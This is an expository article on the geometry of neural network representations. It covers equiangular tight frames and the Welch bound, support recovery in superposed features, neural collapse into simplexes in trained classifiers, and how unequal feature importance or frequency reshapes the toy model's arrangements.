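The vectors meet the bound only if both inequalities in the derivation become equalities. This requires all the nonzero eigenvalues to equal n/m, which makes the vectors a tight frame, and every pair of vectors to have the same absolute inner product. Unit vectors that satisfy both conditions form an equiangular tight frame, or ETF. Every regular simplex is an ETF, including the one that the class means approach in a trained classifier.

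Most combinations of n and m have no ETF. In *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, Strohmer and Heath call vectors a Grassmannian frame if they have the lowest coherence possible for their number and dimension, whether or not they reach the Welch bound. For five vectors in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 1/√6, but the lowest possible coherence is 1/√5, the same as for six vectors, so removing one of the icosahedron's six diagonals doesn't let the other five spread further apart.

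A real ETF in m dimensions can contain at most m(m+1)/2 vectors. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) outlines a proof that replaces each vector W_i with the m-by-m matrix W_iW_iᵀ. Multiplying two of these matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives (W_i·W_j)². In an ETF with coherence μ below 1, this sum is 1 when i = j and μ² otherwise, which makes the matrices linearly independent. A symmetric m-by-m matrix has m(m+1)/2 free entries, so at most that many can be independent. The limit is 3 vectors in the plane, 6 in three dimensions and 5,050 in 100 dimensions.

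An ETF that reaches this limit corresponds to a regular simplex. If we subtract 1/m times the identity from each of its tables, the resulting tables have equal lengths, add up to zero, and have the same inner product with one another. They lie in a space of m(m+1)/2 − 1 dimensions, one fewer than their number, so they are the corners of the simplex. For example, the six diagonals of the icosahedron correspond to a simplex in five dimensions.

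Strohmer and Heath describe how Conway, Hardin and Sloane used this translation to apply Rankin's results on spherical caps to sets of lines. When the number of vectors exceeds the limit of m(m+1)/2, Rankin's theorem implies that two of the shifted tables are at most 90° apart, so some pair of vectors has an absolute inner product of at least 1/√m. The Welch bound is always lower than 1/√m, so these sets can't reach it, which gives another proof that no ETF exceeds the limit.

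### Which sizes exist

Most sizes below the limit are impossible too. Leaving aside simplexes and the case n = 2m, an ETF requires both

√(m(n−1)/(n−m)) and √((n−m)(n−1)/m)

to be odd integers. The first of these is 1/μ. For 28 vectors in seven dimensions, they are 3 and 9, and such an ETF exists. When n = 2m, m must be odd and 2m−1 must be a sum of two squares. Fickus and Mixon list the sizes that pass these tests, and the table below gives a selection, with the status in the 2016 edition.

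| m | n | 1/μ | Real ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | √5 | Exists (icosahedron) |
| 4 | 8 | √7 | Impossible, since m is even |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | Exists |
| 6 | 16 | 3 | Exists |
| 7 | 28 | 3 | Exists, largest possible |
| 19 | 76 | 5 | Impossible |
| 20 | 96 | 5 | Impossible |
| 23 | 276 | 5 | Exists, largest possible |
| 37 | 148 | 7 | Open |
| 47 | 1,128 | 7 | Impossible |

No real ETF exists at the sizes in 19, 20 and 47 dimensions, even though they pass the integer test. Mathematicians ruled out the first two using graphs. They start with a real ETF, pick one vector, and reverse others so that all have a positive inner product with it. Then they remove that vector and link any two of the rest whose inner product is negative. The resulting graph is always strongly regular, meaning that every node has the same number of neighbours and that the number of neighbours two nodes share depends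 only on whether they are linked. For the icosahedron, the graph of the five remaining diagonals is a pentagon. An ETF therefore can't exist if there is no strongly regular graph of the required size.

With complex numbers, the limit rises to m² and far fewer conditions are known. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, added one by proving that no complex ETF has a size strictly between m² − m + 1 and m². The toy model's weights are real, so the stricter conditions for real ETFs apply to it.

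The experiment with 400 features used a model with 30 hidden dimensions. In 30 dimensions, no odd value of 1/μ gives a whole number of vectors, and n = 60 fails because 30 is even, so the only real ETFs are 30 perpendicular vectors and the simplex of 31. The model therefore can't store 32 or more features as one ETF, but it can put pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, which are all ETFs, in perpendicular subspaces. Pentagons and square antiprisms aren't ETFs, because they exceed the limits of three equiangular lines in two dimensions and six in three dimensions.

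Dropping the tight-frame condition and requiring only equal angles doesn't help much. Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026), in *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18-20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*, report proofs that the largest sets of equiangular lines in 18, 19 and 20 dimensions have 57, 72 and 90 lines, less than half of m(m+1)/2 in each case. They also cite earlier results that the maximum from 24 to 41 dimensions is 276, the same number of lines that fit in 23 dimensions. For large m, the maximum does grow in proportion to m², as *Equiangular lines and eigenvalue multiplicities* (2024) explains, and in the known constructions of that size the angles approach 90°.

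The angles in a network do not have to be exactly equal. The Welch bound is still a useful lower limit, and researchers have measured how close language models' weights come to it.

### Three ways to be even

The most even arrangement depends on what "even" means. It can mean that the average squared interference is low, that no two features have a large positive or negative overlap, or that no two features point in similar directions.

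The first is the easiest to achieve. The sum of all squared inner products among unit vectors is their frame potential, and it equals n²/m exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that every local minimum of the frame potential is a global minimum, and *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) explains the result. Vectors that move to lower the potential therefore can't settle in a second-best arrangement. The Thomson and Tammes problems, by contrast, appear to have exponentially many local minima that are not global.

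The frame potential is stationary exactly when every vector is an eigenvector of the frame operator, which full capacity also requires. A triangle perpendicular to an antipodal pair meets this condition, but with unit vectors its potential is 8.5, above the minimum of 25/3 ≈ 8.33 for five vectors in three dimensions. Tilting the two vectors of the pair out of their shared line can lower the potential. Yet trained toy models form a triangle and a pair, which is evidence that they aren't simply minimising the average squared interference.

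Low coherence is a stricter aim than low average squared interference. Equiangular tight frames (ETFs) achieve both where they exist. Where they don't, the arrangement with the lowest coherence is another Grassmannian frame, which need not be tight.

Both aims ignore signs, because reversing a vector doesn't change the size of any inner product. A spherical code limits only the signed inner product, so it allows two vectors to be exact opposites. The difference is clearest for six features in three dimensions:

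| Aim | Best possible | Three antipodal pairs | Six icosahedron diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mean squared inner product | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Low largest absolute inner product | 0.447 | 1 | 0.447 |
| Low largest signed inner product | 0 | 0 | 0.447 |
| Low squared positive interference per feature | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the interference left after a ReLU with zero bias when one feature is active, assuming the most favourable choice of ends for the diagonals. Antipodal pairs, the figure the toy model uses most, are as good as any arrangement on average interference. Their coherence is the worst possible, because their absolute inner product is 1, the maximum for unit vectors. Choosing vectors for low coherence would therefore rule them out, even though they are ideal for a ReLU readout as long as the two features in a pair are never active together.

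To represent many more features, a ReLU readout can store two features on each line of an ETF, one at each end. The six diagonals of the icosahedron then give its twelve corners. The 276 lines in 23 dimensions give 552 directions, and the largest signed inner product between any two of them is still only 1/5. According to *Existence and nonexistence of spherical 5-designs of minimal type* (2025), an ETF of the largest possible size, together with its negatives, always forms a tight spherical 5-design. The average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these points equals its average over the whole sphere, and no smaller set of points has this property. This is a much stronger kind of evenness than that of a tight frame.

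Such a code suits extremely sparse inputs. A threshold of 1/5 removes all interference from a single active feature, and by the earlier formula for thresholds, each feature then saves 0.968 of what perfect storage would save. Together, the 552 features save about 534 times as much as one perfectly stored feature, compared with 46 times for 23 antipodal pairs. But these figures count only inputs with one active feature. When two features are active and both have an inner product of 1/5 with an absent feature, their sum of 2/5 exceeds the threshold. For inputs with two active features to be rare, the density must be far below 1/552.

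### How many active features can a network recover?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active at once before the readout misidentifies which ones are active. In their version of the toy model, each feature is either 0 or 1. The network succeeds on an input x if ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for every active feature and zero for every inactive one. They call this support recovery, because the support of x is the set of its nonzero entries.

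Their first theorem assumes that each feature is active independently with probability p. For unit vectors, they choose the bias

b_i = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} W_i·W_j

The second part cancels the average interference, and the first puts the threshold halfway between absent and present. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is then

(x_i − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)(x_j − p)

It has the right sign whenever the sum is smaller than 1/2 in absolute value. If the vectors form a tight frame and k = pn features are active on average, the variance of the sum is at most k/m, so the interference is typically no larger than about √(k/m). All n readouts have to be right at once, which lowers the limit on k by a factor of log n. The network recovers every active feature with high probability as long as k is well below m/log n and the coherence is well below 1/log n.

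The constants in this theorem are large. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, with coherence at the Welch bound and a 99% success rate, the theorem covers an average of about 58 active features.

The guarantee is weaker if it has to hold for every possible set of k active features, because some sets contain features whose interference all has the same sign. Each contributes about 1/√m, so roughly √m of them are enough to cause an error. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test. Some bias works for all sets of up to k features if and only if, for every feature, the k largest positive inner products with other features and the k−1 largest negative ones, taken in absolute value, add up to less than the feature's squared length. The sum of the positive ones is the highest reading an absent feature can have, and the sum of the negative ones is the most an active feature's reading can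 fall.

Any two distinct vectors in a regular simplex in m dimensions have inner product −1/m, so the simplex passes the test up to k = m. Any m of its m+1 features can be active at once and still be recovered, and recovery fails only when all of them are active. Antipodal pairs pass only for k = 1, because two opposite features cancel when both are active.

For real ETFs with more than m+1 vectors, the theorem gives the exact threshold. The largest k is 1/μ rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. This is 1 for the icosahedron's diagonals, 2 for the 276 vectors in 23 dimensions and 3 for 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, where 1/μ is 7. The halving occurs because the link to strongly regular graphs makes positive and negative inner products fairly balanced for all vectors except possibly one, so an adversary can always find enough of both kinds.

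For random codes, whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the proven guarantee is smaller by a factor of about √(log n). With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, this guarantee covers any set of 4 active features with a probability of at least 90%. An ETF whose coherence μ met the Welch bound would cover any set of 53, but no real ETF of that size exists, because 1/μ would be about 105.4, which is not an integer.

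The square root comes from the linear readout, not from the hidden vector. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination, while decoders that search for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Support recovery and squared error reward different things

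The toy model minimises squared error, which can be low when support recovery fails and high when it succeeds. If an absent feature reads as 0.01, support recovery fails, but the squared error is only 0.0001. The same reading for an active feature with value 1 gives a squared error of 0.98, even though support recovery succeeds. Rescaling the weights and bias can fix such shrinkage when it is uniform, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of their random-support theorem that limits the size of every error. Support recovery also has to exclude weak features, because no fixed threshold separates very weak ones from interference.

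The theorems assume fixed weights, so they show what a good arrangement allows but not whether training would find it. A worst-case guarantee can also favour an arrangement that does worse on average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with an ETF in 25 dimensions whose 50 vectors add up to zero. This ETF always recovers three active features, while 25 antipodal pairs fail on the 6% of such inputs where two of the three features are opposites. With six active features chosen at random, the antipodal pairs do better. A count of the possible sign combinations, using the best common threshold, gives an average of 1.8 misread features per input for the ETF and 0.6 for the antipodal pairs.

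This advantage disappears in large spaces. With 2m features, of which k are active on average, about k²/(4m) antipodal pairs have both members active, so failures become common once k exceeds √m. A tight frame with low coherence keeps working until k is on the order of m/log n. The total interference is the same for antipodal pairs and an ETF, but antipodal pairs concentrate it in rare collisions, while an ETF spreads it over every pair of features.

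## Why do the classes of a trained classifier form a simplex?

The regular simplex also appears in image classifiers, most of which have more dimensions than classes and so don't require superposition. A classifier turns each image into a hidden vector h with m entries. Its last layer has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each of the K classes, and the score for class k is z_k = w_k·h + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

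Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. The error stays at zero while the loss keeps falling, and four things happen together, which they named neural collapse:

- All the training images in a class end up with nearly the same hidden vector, the class mean.
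- Measured from their common average, the class means become equally long and equally spaced, so they form a regular simplex.
- Each weight vector w_k lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

They trained three standard kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each with the same number of images in every class. For the first property, they compared the spread of hidden vectors around their class means with the spread of the class means themselves. For the second, they measured how much the centred means varied in length, how much the cosines between them varied, and how far those cosines were from −1/(K−1). For the third, they measured the distance between the rescaled weights and the rescaled class means, and for the fourth,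 how often the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule. All of these measures fell during training.

### Where the cosine comes from

For any K unit vectors u_1, …, u_K, the squared length of their sum can't be negative:

0 ≤ ‖Σ u_k‖² = K + Σ_{i≠j} u_i·u_j

The last sum has K(K−1) terms, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K−1). The largest cosine can't be below the average, so no arrangement can give every pair a cosine below −1/(K−1). The largest cosine equals this bound only if the vectors add up to zero and all their cosines are equal.

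Centred class means always add up to zero, so once they have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of them is −1/(K−1) whatever their arrangement. The evidence for a simplex is therefore that the individual cosines stop varying from pair to pair.

Vectors with these cosines form the same simplex as K perpendicular vectors projected into one fewer dimension, so they span exactly K−1 dimensions.

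With ten classes, the angle is 96.4°. With 1,000 classes it is 90.06°, which is hard to tell from a right angle. In these networks the angle exceeds 90° only because the class means are centred. h comes out of a ReLU, so its entries are never negative and two uncentred means can't be more than 90° apart. If a network gives each class a mean of the same length at right angles to all the others, subtracting the overall average projects the means perpendicular to (1,1,…,1) and produces a simplex, just as it turned three perpendicular features into a triangle. A simplex of centred means is therefore compatible with classes that don't overlap at all.

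### The argument from cross-entropy and weight decay

Most explanations ignore everything below the last layer and treat the hidden vector of each training image as a free variable. Researchers call this the unconstrained-features model, where "features" means the entries of h, not properties of the input. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) still uses it. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) derived a version from weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Their version caps the average of ‖w_k‖² at E_W and the average of ‖h‖² at E_H. The second cap stands in for weight decay in all the lower layers, a step they describe as heuristic.

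With equal class sizes and no biases, a short argument gives the optimum. The loss on an image of class k is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j − z_k))

For each image, let g be the average amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the K−1 others. Because the exponential function is convex, the loss for a given g is lowest when the correct score exceeds all the others by the same amount. This minimum loss is log(1 + (K−1)e^(−g)), which is also convex and decreases with g. The average loss over the training set is therefore lowest, for a given average g, when g is the same for every image, and this minimum falls as the average g increases.

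It remains to make that average as large as possible. If w̄ is the average of the weight vectors, then

g = K/(K−1) × (w_k − w̄)·h

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (w_k − w̄)·h is at most √(E_W E_H). The average equals this bound only if w̄ = 0 and every image's hidden vector is the same multiple of its class's weight vector. These conditions account for the first and third properties of neural collapse.

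The classes form a simplex because the correct score exceeds all the others by the same amount. This makes w_k·w_k − w_j·w_k the same for every pair of classes. Swapping j and k shows that the weight vectors have equal lengths, so the inner products between different vectors are also equal. The vectors sum to zero, so they form a regular simplex, provided m is at least K−1. Since the class means also have equal lengths, the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean.

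*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) notes that published proofs usually combine these kinds of inequality. It also restates a result by Zhu and colleagues that, when m > K−1, the weight-decay version of the model has no bad local minima, because every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle from which some direction leads downhill. In the toy model, by contrast, training can get stuck at a pentagon.

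The argument depends on both parts of the objective. Softmax probabilities don't change if all the scores rise by the same amount, so a nonzero w̄ uses up some of the weight budget without improving the predictions. With squared error, targets of 0 and 1, and no bias, a common shift does affect the loss, and the best weight vectors are perpendicular instead. Adding a bias restores the simplex, because the bias can supply the common shift. Fang and colleagues prove that collapse doesn't occur in their model if the limit on h uses any power of its entries other than the square.

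### How far real networks follow the model

The argument's weak point is that it assumes the hidden vectors can be chosen freely, when a real network has to compute them from images. Newer proofs include more of that network. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that wide networks trained with weight decay exhibit neural collapse, and a 2026 proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers.

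The simplex is not necessarily the global optimum in models where several layers are free to vary and weight decay acts on all of them. Weight decay then favours low-rank weights, while the simplex occupies all K−1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which studies networks trained to do modular arithmetic, cites such models. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that collapse also depends on the algorithm that updates the weights.

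The evidence is also weaker for images outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but reports no collapse on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10. In AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers said they did see collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that neither hidden layers in deep networks nor recordings from a visual area of the brain support the collapse hypothesis. The simplex is therefore best established for training images, in networks trained well past zero error on classes of equal size.

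### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex in m dimensions has m+1 corners, but some classifiers can have far more classes than that. Face-recognition systems treat each person as a class, and language models treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes what replaces the simplex when all the weight vectors and hidden vectors have length 1. The network divides its scores by a temperature τ before applying the softmax. As τ approaches zero, the loss depends only on the smallest margin between a correct score and the highest incorrect score for the same example.

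For fixed weight vectors, the best hidden vector for class k is the unit vector h that maximises the margin, which is the smallest value of (w_k − w_j)·h over the other classes j. If w_k lies outside the convex hull of the other weight vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them), the largest possible margin is the distance from w_k to that hull, and h points along the shortest line from the hull to w_k. The network therefore does best when the smallest of these distances across all classes is as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues call such an arrangement a softmax code.

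In the plane, the softmax codes are the regular polygons. The distance from a corner to the convex hull of the other corners is 1.5 for a triangle, 1 for a square, 0.69 for a pentagon and 0.5 for a hexagon.

The Tammes problem is similar, but it maximises the smallest distance between two points instead of the distance from a point to the hull of the rest. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the two problems have the same solutions, and they prove it for m = 2 and for K ≤ m+1. If every point in the solutions has a neighbour at the smallest distance, the two problems agree exactly when self-duality holds, meaning that the hidden vectors align with the weight vectors. Points with room to move, called rattlers, break this condition, but they occur in only 31 of the 182 known Tammes solutions that Jiang and colleagues count.

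To test the theory, a ResNet18 with its hidden vector cut to ten dimensions was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. With a small temperature, the smallest distance to the hull approached the best value, and the hidden vectors collapsed onto the weight vectors of their classes. Small temperatures also gave the best test accuracy.

When the classes are no longer equally far apart, it matters which class gets which corner. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-dimensional classifier on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The weight vectors formed a square, and cats and dogs were neighbours in all five runs. Fixing the weights with cats and dogs at opposite corners gave a test accuracy of 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that made them neighbours. The loss in the unconstrained-features model is the same for all three arrangements, so the tendency for cats and dogs to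 be neighbours must come from the images or the way the network processes them.

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) solved the case of m+2 to 2m classes in m dimensions. The softmax codes in this range are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors are less than 90° apart, so they split into the same perpendicular groups as features without positive interference, and they are all self-dual.

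At any positive temperature τ, these codes differ in loss, and Alcala and colleagues prove that the best ones consist of exactly K−m regular simplexes that together span the space. When τ is small enough, the best code has one large simplex and otherwise only antipodal pairs. When τ is large enough, the simplexes are as equal in size as possible. For example, six classes in four dimensions form a tetrahedron and a pair at low temperature, and two triangles at high temperature. Evaluating their formula gives a switching temperature of about 0.51. Jiang and colleagues mention 1/30 as a value used in practice, which is far below the switch, where the tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss.

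When the number of classes K exceeds 2m, the softmax codes are mostly unknown. Alcala and colleagues report from earlier work that the points spread uniformly over the sphere as K grows without limit and m stays fixed.

### Unequal class sizes

The symmetry of the simplex depends on the classes having equal numbers of training examples. Fang and colleagues considered majority classes with R times as many training images as the minority classes. In their model, the minority weight vectors move closer together as R grows, and above a finite threshold they become identical. The network then gives all the minority classes the same probability, so it can't distinguish between them. Fang and colleagues named this minority collapse.

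They found the threshold by solving the model numerically, and proved the collapse only in the limit as R goes to infinity. They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, and the angles between the minority weight vectors shrank to zero. In a comparison on CIFAR10, the model also predicted quite accurately the value of R at which this happened. This supports the model more strongly than its account of the balanced case does, because nobody had observed minority collapse before the model predicted it.

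A network in this state misclassifies some of its training images, so it never reaches the terminal phase that Papyan, Han and Donoho studied. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyzed the case where the network fits every training image and the weight decay is vanishingly small. In their solution, the scores don't depend on the class imbalance. Up to a common scale, the correct class scores 1 − 1/K and every other class −1/K. They call this the simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) geometry.

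The scores alone don't determine the vectors, because a longer weight vector can make up for a shorter hidden vector. The solution is the set of weight and hidden vectors that produces the scores with the smallest total squared length, and it comes from the singular value decomposition of the table of scores. That table has one column per training image, so larger classes affect the solution more. The next table shows the results of their formulas for four classes, two large and two small.

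| Size ratio R | Angle between the two majority weight vectors | Angle between the two minority weight vectors | Length of majority relative to minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.5° | 109.5° | 1 |
| 10 | 117.3° | 85.4° | 1.41 |
| 100 | 118.4° | 55.9° | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 118.5° | 33.3° | 1.87 |

At R = 1 the figure is a regular tetrahedron. As R grows, the angle between the minority weight vectors slowly shrinks. When half of the classes are minorities, it passes 90° at exactly R = 7 for any number of classes above two. The hidden vectors change in the opposite way. At R = 10, those of the majority classes are 0.66 times as long as those of the minority classes, and they no longer line up exactly with their weight vectors.

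Minority collapse and SELI apply to different amounts of weight decay. With equal class sizes, any positive amount gives a simplex unless it is strong enough to shrink all the vectors to zero. With unequal sizes, Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that no positive amount gives the SELI geometry exactly, and that weak weight decay doesn't produce minority collapse at any finite R. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on unbalanced image datasets, the vectors came closer to SELI than to the simplex, but the match got worse as the imbalance increased. Some engineers try to restore the simplex when a few classes have most of the data, as in *Space Alignment Matters* (2025).

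### What carries over to superposed features

Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite neural collapse when they introduce frame theory as a tool for studying superposition. The classifier and the ReLU output model can have the same Gram matrix, a multiple of the projection perpendicular to (1,1,…,1), but they lose the (1,1,…,1) direction for different reasons. In the classifier, this direction has no effect on the probabilities, so weight decay removes it even when there are hundreds of spare dimensions. In the toy model, every output has to match its own target, so the direction carries information. If the toy model had as many dimensions as features, it would store the features at right angles with no error, and they would no longer form a simplex.

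The classifier also never needs to store a sum of two class vectors, because each image has one correct class. In the toy model, several features can be active at once, and the errors on those inputs help determine whether pairs, triangles or tetrahedra are best. A theory of classifiers leaves those errors out. It also treats each class's hidden vector as a free variable, whereas the toy model's hidden vector is always the weighted sum of the active features' directions.

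The explanation for why classifiers form regular simplexes also doesn't apply to features. Lowering the score of a wrong class always reduces cross-entropy loss, even when that score is already negative, so training keeps pushing classes apart beyond 90°. For features that are active one at a time, this pressure stops at 90°, so their simplexes can be irregular.

The limits on how many vectors can stay at least 90° apart do carry over, because they concern only vectors and angles. With exactly 2m classes or features, the vectors in both models tend to form antipodal pairs.

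With more than 2m classes or features, the two models' arrangements differ again. Seven classes in a plane form a regular heptagon at low temperature, because the classifier has to distinguish all seven. The toy model can store five of seven features as a pentagon and leave out the other two, which adds only those two features' squared error to the loss. The nearest equivalent in a classifier is minority collapse, in which the neglected classes share a weight vector, whereas a neglected feature's vector in the toy model usually shrinks to almost zero.

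## What happens when features differ in importance or frequency?

Regular figures such as the pentagon form when all features are interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues point out that features in real networks almost certainly are not. Their small experiments suggest that making features unequal distorts a regular figure up to a point, after which the model jumps to a different one. The simplest case of such a jump has two features and one hidden dimension.

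### Two features and one dimension

Suppose both features have density p, and their importances are 1 and I. Elhage and colleagues compare giving the dimension to the first feature (W = [1, 0]), giving it to the second (W = [0, 1]), and storing both as an antipodal pair (W = [1, −1]).

The model outputs the average value, p/2, for a feature it drops, so the expected squared error is the feature's variance. A feature that is active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 has a mean square of p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4. The model should drop the less important feature, which costs

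min(1, I) × (p/3 − p²/4)

The pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². If the smaller of the two values is s, the weaker feature reads as 0 and the stronger one reads s too low, so both have a squared error of s². The smaller of two uniform values has density 2(1−s), so the average of s² is

∫₀¹ s² × 2(1−s) ds = 1/6

The pair therefore costs (1+I)p²/6. Comparing the two costs shows that the pair wins when

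p < 4I/(2+5I) for I ≤ 1, and p < 4/(5+2I) for I ≥ 1

With equal importances, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. It drops to 0.16 when one feature is ten times as important as the other. For very small I, it is close to 2I. Storing the minor feature can reduce the loss by at most Ip/3, but each collision also damages the major feature by an amount that doesn't shrink with I.

The best loss is continuous at the threshold, but its slope changes abruptly. For I = 1, the loss rises with p at a rate of 0.38 just below p = 4/7 and 0.05 just above it. Elhage and colleagues call the change a first-order phase change, a term from physics, because of this kink.

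### The trained models and McGrath's exact solution

To test the calculation, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has the same three regions as the theoretical one, with sharp changes between them, but it is blurry around the point where all three meet. According to the formulas, that point is at I = 1 and p = 4/7.

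Tom McGrath's exact loss for this case explains the blur. The best weights don't have to be one of the three candidates, and in some places they shift smoothly as the density changes. The change from an antipodal pair to McGrath's "confused feature" phase, in which both features point the same way, appears abrupt. Near some of the boundaries the loss has two minima, and training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the other.

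McGrath left out the biases, which helps explain the confused phase. Without a bias, the model can't output the average value of a dropped feature, so dropping it adds p/3 to the error instead of p/3 − p²/4. If both features share a direction, each output is (x₁+x₂)/2, and for equal importances the total error is exactly p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature in a model with a bias. Without biases, sharing a direction therefore gives a lower error than dropping a feature at every density. It also gives a lower error than the antipodal pair above a density of about 0.58, even if the pair's length can be adjusted.

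With smaller weights and a bias, an antipodal pair of equally important features can do at least as well as dropping one feature at any density. When the weights are 0.71 and −0.71 and both outputs have a bias of p/2, the total error before the ReLU is again p/3 − p²/4. The ReLU can't increase this error, because it only changes negative outputs to 0. The threshold of 4/7 applies to a pair with weights of exactly 1 and −1 and no bias.

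### A rare feature is easier to store than an unimportant one

Making a feature rarer or less important reduces its contribution to the loss either way, but the effect on an antipodal pair is very different. If features i and j have their own densities and importances, the pair costs

(I_i + I_j) p_i p_j / 6

With equal importances, the pair has a loss of p₁p₂/3, while dropping the second feature gives a loss of p₂/3 − p₂²/4. The pair is better whenever p₁ < 1 − 3p₂/4. If the second feature is a tenth as frequent as the first, the pair is better as long as the first feature's density is below about 0.93. If the second feature is instead equally frequent but a tenth as important, the density of both features has to be below 0.16.

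A rare feature seldom interferes with its partner because the two are seldom active at the same time. An unimportant feature that is often active interferes as much as an equally frequent important one would, making the reconstruction of its partner less accurate. The formula also implies that, for equally important features, the pairing with the least interference matches the most frequent feature with the rarest, the second most frequent with the second rarest, and so on.

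### Which features share a dimension

With three features in two dimensions, the model has to choose which features to pair as well as whether to form a pair. Elhage and colleagues give the first two features importance 1 and vary the importance I of the third. They compare four strategies, whose costs follow from the formulas for two features:

| Strategy | Direction lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | (0,0,1) | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
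| Drop one of the others | (1,0,0) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the third feature with one of the others | (0,1,1) | (1+I)p²/6 |
| Pair the first two, and give the third its own dimension | (1,1,0) | p²/3 |

When the third feature matters less than the others, it either shares a dimension or isn't represented. When it matters more, it gets its own dimension and the other two share one. The threshold for sharing then stays at 4/7 however important the third feature becomes, because that feature is no longer part of the trade-off.

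Elhage and colleagues left out the triangle, which discards the direction (1,1,1). With unit lengths and zero biases, at every value of I, one of the four strategies has a lower loss than the triangle, as is also true when all three features are equal.

The same reasoning explains the order in which features enter superposition in their model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all densities are equal, the cost of a pair depends only on the sum of the two importances. It is therefore cheapest to give the most important features their own dimensions and form pairs from the least important features that the model stores. Each additional pair brings in one new feature from below and takes away one dedicated dimension from above:

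| Newly stored feature | Feature that loses its own dimension | Ratio of importances | Worthwhile below density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 5th | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 7th | 4th | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8th | 3rd | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 9th | 2nd | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 1st | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These thresholds are calculated for pairs with weights of 1 and −1, so trained models may switch at slightly different densities. Elhage and colleagues saw the same order in their models, where pairs came first and other figures gradually replaced them as the number of stored features grew. Five dimensions can hold only ten features in pairs, so an eleventh would require another figure. A model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.9 gave essentially the same picture, rescaled.

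### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Rarity helps much less once there are too many features to fit in antipodal pairs, because features then interfere even when only one is active. Elhage and colleagues studied this with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five had a density of 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature active more often, the others moved away from it, and when they made it active less often, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, its vector became zero and the other four features formed two antipodal pairs.

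The part of the loss from inputs with one active feature accounts for all of this. With unit lengths and zero biases, it is proportional to

Σ_{dropped i} p_i I_i + Σ_{i≠j} p_i I_j max(0, cos θ_ij)²

The second sum weights each false reading by how often feature i causes it and how much an error on feature j matters. If the unusual feature is ρ times as frequent as the others, the repulsion between it and each neighbour is (1+ρ)/2 times as strong as between two ordinary features. Rarity can therefore reduce the repulsion by at most half, because the neighbours still trigger false readings of the feature however rare it is. Changing the feature's importance by a factor of ρ has the same effect on this expression, so the large difference between rarity and unimportance in a pair comes entirely from inputs where both features are active.

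Minimising the second sum shows roughly how far the corners move. If the unusual feature is twice as frequent as the others, the angle between it and each neighbour grows from 72° to about 77°, and the other three angles shrink to about 69°. If it is half as frequent, the angles on either side of it shrink to about 68° and the other three grow to about 74.5°. Trained models also adjust lengths and biases, so their angles will differ somewhat.

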